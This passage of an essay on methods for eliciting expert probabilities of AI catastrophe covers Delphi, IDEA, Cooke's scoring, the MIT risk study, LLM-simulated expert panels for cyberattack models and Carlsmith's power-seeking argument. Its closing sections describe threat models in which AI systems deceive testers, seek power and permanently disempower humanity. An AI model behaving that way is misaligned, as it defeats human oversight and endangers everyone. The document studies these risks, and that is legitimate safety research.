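Analysts can ask experts for an 80% interval directly, or they can let experts state their own confidence level for an interval and then rescale it to 80%. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which experts were less overconfident with the second method.

The stretching is crude, particularly near a limit. If Ben estimates that 3% of AI companies would defy a safety order, with a range of 1% to 10% and 50% confidence, the lower end of his 80% interval is −0.2%. The analyst replaces this with zero, a figure Ben never gave. Experts therefore see their rescaled intervals after the first round and can correct them in the second.

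For the probability of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, IDEA asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates, because a fourth question would ask people how confident they are in their own degree of belief. If Ana says 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 10%, no later observation could show whether the "true" probability was inside her range. Hanea and colleagues accept that critics can fault such bounds for having no clear definition. They keep them mainly because thinking about the bounds improves the best estimate, and partly because the width shows how unsure a person is compared with others. The rescaling formula is therefore useful for the quantities that feed into an estimate of AI risk, but shouldn't be used on the probability of catastrophe itself.

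### How Cooke's model scores experts

In Cooke's model, an expert answers each test question with three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as the expert being scored. Suppose Ana's four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers to ten questions. Her score is 0.83, which *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives as the highest possible with ten questions. Ben's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should have contained nine of them, and his score is about 0.002.

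An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all the values under consideration. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of 0.55 for the answers 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for the narrower 40, 50 and 60.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If Ana's information score averages 0.55 and Ben's 1.14, their products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so Ana gets more than 99% of the weight even though Ben's answers are twice as informative. The model also gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the analyst scores the combined panel as if it were one more expert and chooses the value that gives the panel the best score.

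Scores as low as Ben's are common. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is calibrated.

### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Hanea and Nane prefer test questions about the same subject as the real ones, whose answers become known shortly after the elicitation. No such questions exist for AI catastrophe, so an organizer would have to use substitutes. Experts could forecast how the next model will score on a benchmark, or whether a developer will delay a release for safety reasons. They could also estimate the results of a safety test that a company has run but not published. Questions on related subjects could cover losses from cyberattacks, or how long governments took to respond to past disasters.

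Each one tests only part of what an expert would need to know, and skill at one part may not extend to the others. An organizer could therefore test people separately on each part of the main question, much as Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels for different sub-disciplines.

The question format is another obstacle, because almost all applications of Cooke's model concern quantities, whereas a catastrophe by a given date either happens or doesn't. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more test questions and analysts have rarely used it. Analysts also can't safely assume that skill at one format carries over to another. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

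The answers to test questions about AI also tend to share a cause. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress may be wrong about coding, mathematics and company revenue for that one reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that this dependence makes calibrated experts look miscalibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each added question helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

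Test questions can still reveal that someone is badly overconfident or doesn't know the subject. Lorenz and Fritz, who study AI models as panelists, treat accuracy on checkable questions as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an estimator on unobservable quantities. The same standard seems reasonable for human experts on AI catastrophe. It would justify questioning some estimates more closely, but not giving one expert's 20% ten times the weight of another's 1%.

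### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. A third option is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert back. This "geometric mean of odds" is about 4%. The table shows how changes in the panel affect each result.

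| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The lowest estimate becomes 0.001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| The highest estimate becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Five more experts join, all at 0.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The best argument for the mean is that it gives weight to the possibility that any one of the experts is right. If you believe that exactly one of the five has the right probability, and have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean, 15.2%. But the mean depends heavily on the highest estimates, and the top two account for 92% of it here.

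Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes, so that a single extreme answer can't move the result far. But the median discards most of the information in the panel's answers. The panel's median would still be 5% if its two most worried experts had said 6%.

If new evidence doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of those odds also doubles, so the analyst gets the same result whether they combine the estimates before or after the update. With the ordinary mean, averaging the experts' updated estimates gives 22.3%, while updating their original average gives 26.4%. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very small probabilities, and a single answer of 0% brings the whole result to zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's answers fell by orders of magnitude when the question format changed, so the difference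 between 0.1% and 0.001% may be the least reliable information in the set.

None of these rules is right for every purpose, and here the choice changes the headline estimate by a factor of almost four. An organizer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers and publish every individual estimate with its rationale. Readers can then apply a different rule and tell this panel from one in which all five experts said 5%. Hemming and colleagues also recommend reporting individual final estimates. The last row of the table shows that the result also depends on whom the organizer invited, which is another reason to publish the details.

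IDEA usually combines experts' ranges by averaging their lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately, which can produce a range that every expert rules out. If Ana is sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10 and Ben is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, the combined range is 45 to 55. Averaging their full probability distributions would keep both possibilities. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the limits gave results so poorly calibrated that they failed a standard statistical test in 18 of 33 studies. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge evidence of this kind, but keep averaging the limits for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

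### How accurate the protocols have been in other fields

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi beat a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary group meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The 12 wins overstate the support for Delphi, because only five of those studies found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds. In the other seven, the gains were inconsistent, too small to be statistically significant or limited to certain conditions. Many of the experiments used students, who had no special knowledge of the subject. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), reported the same counts and found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

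Two of the mixed results matter for AI risk. In one study, Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is the main question about AI catastrophe. In another, naval personnel and staff from a computing company became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields but less accurate on questions outside them.

The main test of IDEA was in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used the protocol to answer at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. They worked in groups of about ten. From the third year, the organizers put the previous year's best performers in separate groups without telling them. Hemming and colleagues report that discussion made answers more accurate,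 and that past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable forecasters. Because Hemming and colleagues helped develop IDEA, independent trials would be useful. The questions also usually resolved within a year, far sooner than most questions about AI catastrophe.

Cooke's model has the largest body of data. In 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting when both were scored on the same questions used to set the weights. For a fairer check, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions, scored the results on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.001. When 40 older studies were added and splits of every size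 were used, performance weighting won in 54 of 73 studies.

The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less attractive to someone worried mainly about extreme outcomes, which narrow ranges are more likely to miss.

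Other researchers found less benefit. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against his model, giving the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast for tails drops to 32% just when the model has to predict a tail.

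A deeper criticism is that differences in skill between experts may be too unstable to measure, in which case the weights would mostly reflect noise. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued against unequal weights along these lines. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter. Their criticism seems stronger for AI catastrophe than for engineering, because the test questions are so far from the question of interest. Equal weights are the safer default until someone shows that skill on the test questions carries over to that question.

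### Better reasons or conformity

Experts' estimates usually move closer together from one round to the next, but Hanea and colleagues note that this convergence doesn't necessarily bring greater accuracy. Harold Sackman of RAND, whose argument *Delphi Critique* summarizes, accused Delphi of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Rowe and Wright tested which kinds of feedback between rounds help participants improve their forecasts. Some participants received no feedback, some saw only the group's averages, and some saw only other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their accuracy improved the most because their changes tended to be in the right direction. This is good evidence for sharing participants' reasons between rounds.

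Discussion can also correct errors. In one IDEA exercise, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The group's first-round mean was 10.16, although every participant except one had guessed 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The median would have been 0.50 or less from the start, but the participant who guessed too high would not have learned of the mistake from it.

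For estimates of AI catastrophe, the evidence of what caused a change has to come from the records of each round. These should include every expert's estimates, what feedback the expert saw, and the expert's reason for changing or not changing. Suppose a panel's first-round median is 5%, and three of its members revise their answers:

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
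| Ana | 1% | 4% | Had overlooked that the question counts misuse |
| Ben | 20% | 8% | Felt too far from everyone else |
| Chloe | 5% | 12% | Learned of a failed safety test |

The gap between the highest and lowest of the three estimates has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 8. Ana and Ben both moved towards the median, and only the reasons they gave show that Ana corrected a misreading while Ben conformed. Ben may have been sensible to defer to the others, but his second estimate mostly repeats their views, and an average that includes it counts those views twice. Chloe moved away from the median, so group pressure doesn't explain her change.

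Stated reasons can be rationalizations, so it is better to build a check into the study. An organizer could randomly assign half the panel to see only the median and half to see only the reasons. If both halves converge equally, the reasons probably weren't needed for convergence. The comparison should include only people who answered in both rounds. If the experts at 0.1% and 50% in the earlier example drop out after the first round, the remaining estimates run from 1% to 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

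## Delphi and IDEA studies of AI risk, with human and AI panels

Between September and November 2025, researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study divided the subject into 24 risks, from biased decisions and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

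For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

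| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive, design weapons and so on) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, the mean stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24.

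### What counted as catastrophic

These figures are high compared with most estimates of AI catastrophe, but they use a much broader definition. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

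The financial threshold is especially low. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, yet the scale describes this level as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". Two experts who expect the same losses could give very different answers if one goes by the description and the other by the dollar figure. The team had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

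The experts never estimated the probability that at least one of the 18 catastrophes would occur, which depends on how much the risks overlap. If each risk had a 10% probability and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If a single event would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be as low as 10%. Some headings do overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon fits both of the top two.

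People who specialize in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of selection could have raised the estimates. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, only 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these choices but twentieth by severity.

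The paper warns that its percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This is easy to overlook in MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One of its headline findings is that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which can read as a fact about the risks rather than a summary of expert belief.

### Where the MIT panel agreed

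The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They generally thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. The paper gives the second requirement as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.

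By this rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The rule may explain some of this difference. Because 5 is the highest possible rating, a median of 5 means that more than half the panel chose it, which automatically meets the 50% version of the second requirement. The median can be 3 even if only a fifth of the panel chose 3. However, the first requirement is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within a point of it, so the pattern is probably not due only to the rule.

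The team didn't apply the rule to severity, so the finding about 18 of the 24 risks is an average of the panel's views. The experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and a minority with very high estimates could account for much of the result.

Before the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, with at least some of the summaries written by AI. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final answers but not how much answers changed between rounds, so their results don't show whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. Their published data should help anyone who wants to check. Stable answers would still be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, and someone who was tired or busy could leave them unchanged.

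The comments exposed some errors. One expert asked for an extra category for people such as loan applicants rejected by a biased system, although "affected stakeholder" already covered them. Another asked whether to measure harm in total or against a world without AI, which the question did not specify. The team left the results of the question about AI welfare out of its main charts because the comments showed that experts had understood it in different ways. The severity scale did not cover harm to an AI, and the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human rights.

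Experts still disagreed most about risks with few past cases, such as misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. On misalignment, some experts wrote that AI has no goals of its own, while others thought a catastrophe was unlikely but could happen very fast. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. This seems most promising for factual disputes, such as whether AI has its own goals, because Delphi participants can read an opposing comment without answering it. Disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, and more evidence may do little to settle it.

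### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

The MIT study's categories were very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a criminal with an off-the-shelf AI tool. Narrower categories would have given the experts more work than they could do in three rounds.

A project from December 2025 has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine specific kinds of cyberattack and estimate how much AI adds to the harm from each. Every model uses the same basic formula:

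Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by half and doubles both the attempts per group and the success rate, the expected harm rises sixfold to $300 million a year.

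An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one has worked. The product of these estimates is the attack's probability of success. Four steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 6%.

To connect these numbers to AI, the project uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The team ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest and chose five levels of difficulty. For each level, experts estimated the value of a given part of the risk model, assuming that a task at that level was the hardest an AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten and that attackers had full access to the system. Murray and colleagues set out this question in their separate paper on method. When a developer releases a new AI system, an analyst can look up its benchmark score and read off the estimated risk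 without assembling the experts again.

No data directly link benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so the experts have to estimate how the two are related. A benchmark may be only loosely related to what they are estimating. For example, the project had no benchmark for persuasion, so it had to use hacking tasks to estimate whether AI would help criminals get victims to pay.

Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand money. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten parts of the model at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates. IDEA uses four questions for each estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers, as well as written reasons, in each of two rounds. According to the method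 paper, one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

### From a first estimate to the finished model

For the number of attackers, for example, each expert first estimated privately how many criminal groups would carry out this kind of attack at each of the five levels of AI ability. Superforecasters then led the panel in an online discussion.

Some experts thought better AI would bring in few new attackers, because the main barrier isn't technical. Newcomers usually have to join an established ransomware operation, and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. One objection to this was that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a group with a reputation. Another argument was that the number of attackers could rise without any newcomers, since existing groups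 might switch to attacking small businesses. After the meeting, the experts privately gave their second and final estimates.

The analysts turn each final estimate into a probability curve. Suppose Ana's best guess is 300 groups, and the curve that best fits her range runs from 100 to 900. The project's formula for quantities gives a mean of (100 + 4 × 300 + 900) / 6, or about 367. The mean is higher than her best guess because she thinks the true number is more likely to be far above 300 than far below it.

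A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part of the model from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a year's harm. It repeats this many times. Each repetition uses only one expert's curves, so the model never combines Ana's number of attackers with Ben's probability of success. The final distribution also preserves minority views, so if Ana expects great harm and Ben expects little, it includes both possibilities.

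### Disagreement among the nine experts

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference is mathematical, since probabilities, unlike quantities, can't go above 100%. But the experts also doubted what success on hard test tasks would mean for crime. One of the largest disagreements over a probability was about whether a victim would pay. Some experts thought a strong AI could find more damaging data or write more persuasive demands. Others thought payment depended mostly on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outdo any AI.

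Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlations went from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, where 1 would mean that an expert's range always widened with distance from the group. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but the expert could also know something the others don't.

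Asking experts for many separate numbers exposed some probable mistakes. One expert gave a value only a third as high as the starting figure for a world without AI, which suggests they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Neither mistake would have been visible if the experts had estimated only the total harm.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice false probabilities. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities for a world without AI, after falsifying three of them and their rationales. They report that the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a field with many recorded attacks. Researchers could not run the same test on the probability of human extinction, because nobody knows which figures would be false.

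### Panels made of language models

Getting human estimates for the other eight cyber models would have required hundreds more answers from each expert. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the September 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling listed the shortage of suitable experts and the cost of elicitation among the field's limits. The shortage is likely to be worse outside cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues, for instance, expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI.

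The team therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the missing experts. They described five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. They prompted it to analyze the benchmark task, make an initial estimate and check the estimate's range before giving a final answer. Showing the simulated experts the group's results and asking again made little difference, so the team used only one round, which makes the procedure closer to a survey than to Delphi.

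Human and simulated panels both gave estimates for the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies the estimates together. If a panel's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human figures, its estimate of total harm will be one-eighth as large. In the finished model, the increase in risk from AI was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. The comparison can't show which panel was closer to the truth.

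In some of the simulated answers, the model estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks. For two of the nine kinds of attack, its estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 had reduced the expected harm. The explanation it generated was that these tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the model had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which removed the highest values and lowered the mean, so the implied reduction is not reliable evidence about crime.

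Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026) also uses language models in place of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz don't treat accuracy on checkable questions as sufficient for trusting such a panel, and Murray and colleagues' ransomware comparison shows why. If Murray and colleagues had compared only the probabilities, the simulated panel would have looked like a good substitute for the human one.

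The *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (September 2026) used four AI models to forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, which places more than nine-tenths of the risk to 2050 after 2030. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, at least three of the models must have answered 4.5% or more.

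### Whether simulated experts are independent

The four models' answers for 2050 span a narrow range for this subject, with the highest only five times the lowest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which asked a different question, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the sceptical group's. The agreement between the models would be reassuring only if they had reached their answers separately.

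The models' estimates were probably not fully independent. Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of text, including published forecasts of AI risk and arguments about them. A model that answers 6% may have worked through the problem, or it may be repeating something close to the middle of what people have already written. Five characters played by one model have even more in common. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and they suspect that the characters were too similar.

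If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to 1.25. The low price of AI answers is therefore much less of an advantage than it appears, because additional answers soon add almost no information.

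Human experts aren't independent either. They read the same papers, and many work together or had the same teachers. But they have also had different experiences, some of which nobody has written down. In the ransomware discussion, knowledge of how criminal groups recruit and how companies decide whether to pay was at least as important as knowledge of AI. A language model can use such knowledge only if it appears in text.

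### Explicit judgment or a replacement for it

A panel of language models can't make an expert's tacit judgment explicit, because it has no access to that judgment. It produces an estimate with stated reasons, which are useful because people can examine them. But there may be no human expert who agrees with those reasons, and, as with human rationales, they may have had little influence on the estimate.

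Whether the language models replace human judgment depends on how their answers are used. In eight of the nine cyber risk models, the simulated estimates went into the calculation after one human expert had checked them for implausible values. This review could catch large mistakes, but because of anchoring, it's unlikely to have revealed what the expert would have estimated without seeing the language model's figure first. Murray and colleagues mention that anchoring is also a danger when experts are asked to review the starting figures for a world without AI.

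It would be better for human experts to give private estimates before seeing the AI models' answers. Where the two differ widely, as they did on the number of attackers, an expert could explain which of the AI's reasons is wrong and so put some of their own knowledge on record. AI models could also make the first estimates for every part of a large risk model, leaving the few available experts to concentrate on the parts that most affect the result. This would save much of the time without presenting an AI's opinion as the profession's.

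### Ordinary forecasts and catastrophe

A good record on ordinary, short-run questions has the same limits for AI forecasters as for superforecasters. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 depends partly on how quickly AI improves. AI forecasters have underestimated that progress, as the superforecasters and domain experts did, so a panel that mixes people and models would not correct the error.

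A forecaster who has been wrong about the speed of AI should be less certain about catastrophe, but this doesn't mean that 6% is too low. Faster progress could bring dangerous systems sooner, and it could also improve defences or prompt governments to act. Whether the estimate should rise or fall depends on which of these effects is stronger.

Some intermediate quantities are easier to check. Murray and colleagues propose recording their predictions before researchers run controlled studies that compare what people can do with and without help from AI. They also expect some effects to be large enough for security companies to see. In their ransomware work, they predict a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks in one of the benchmarks. Even such a rise would be difficult to interpret, because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing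 at the same time. But human and simulated panels could both make the prediction in advance, and the more accurate panel would deserve somewhat more trust on that part of the problem.

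## Mapping the argument and putting numbers on its premises

Because the ransomware experts estimated each part of the model separately, the analysts could see which parts the experts disagreed about. An argument map can likewise show which claims people disagree about in the whole case for expecting an AI catastrophe, once they have put a probability on each claim.

### From a paragraph to a map

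Suppose Ana writes down why AI worries her:

"Companies are racing to build AI that can run a business or a laboratory by itself, but they don't know how to give it the goals they intend. An AI with the wrong goals would try to gain power, and we would never get that power back."

Ana first has to state her conclusion, which the paragraph leaves out. She settles on "By 2100, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from humanity." She then lists the premises, adds the ones she took for granted, and attaches each objection to the premise it attacks:

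1. Companies will build AI systems capable of taking power from humanity.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
   - Reason A: Some developers won't know how to give a system the goals they intend.
   - Reason B: Some developers who do know how will skip the work because they are racing.
3. Some systems with conflicting goals will seek power.
   - Objection: An AI has no wants, so it can't want power.
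   - Reply: A system trained to complete long tasks may seek power because power helps with most tasks.
4. They will succeed, and people will never regain control.
   - Objection: Early failed attempts would alert people, who would shut the systems down.
5. A permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

In the paragraph, Ana went straight from an AI trying to gain power to people never getting it back, without claiming that the attempt would succeed. Ana also assumed premise 5, which is a judgment about values.

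The numbered premises are joint, so the argument fails if any one of them is false. Either reason A or reason B would be enough to establish premise 2, so they support it independently. Suppose Ana thinks reason A has a 40% chance of producing a system with conflicting goals and reason B a 30% chance, and that the two are unrelated. The chance that at least one produces such a system is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. If she had mapped them as joint premises, she would have multiplied 0.4 by 0.3 and got 12%.

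*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes much the same argument in four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to be dangerous, some of those will have misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones will seek power, and this will disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. There is no single correct number of premises, but the number chosen affects the result when people multiply the premises' probabilities together.

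### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known version of the argument with numbers on its premises while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first appeared in April 2021. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

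Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The deadline is 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
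| Costly failure: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise only 80% because collections of specialized systems, none of them an APS system, might do most of the work people want. He has doubts about alignment difficulty because he thinks a system might deceive its testers only if it has a particular pattern of goals and nobody catches it. He has doubts about costly failure because he expects smaller failures, or "warning shots", to alert people first. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but very far short of a permanent loss of human control.

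He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also felt that the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and many sceptics share this suspicion of multi-step arguments. But the product covers only catastrophes in which every premise is true, so he would add a percentage point or two for the others.

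In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of his judgments changed. For example, raising the disempowerment premise alone from 40% to 80% would give 10.3%, but changes to other premises could also have produced the new total.

Much smaller changes have a similar effect if they apply to every premise. Raising each one by ten points, with a cap of 100%, gives

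0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%,

which is about two and a half times the original. Lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for a claim like these should be 40% or 50%. Ten points also matter more on a low premise than on a high one. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising incentives from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

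Readers can also update the probability of one premise and keep the rest. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and someone who now considers feasibility certain but keeps Carlsmith's other original numbers should put the total at 7.9%.

### Where the reviewers split

Open Philanthropy invited experts to review the report and give their own numbers. In its instructions, it told them that it found even rough probabilities better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the responses of twelve reviewers, whose totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows seven reviewers' figures alongside Carlsmith's, all as percentages.

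| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Costly failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
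| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

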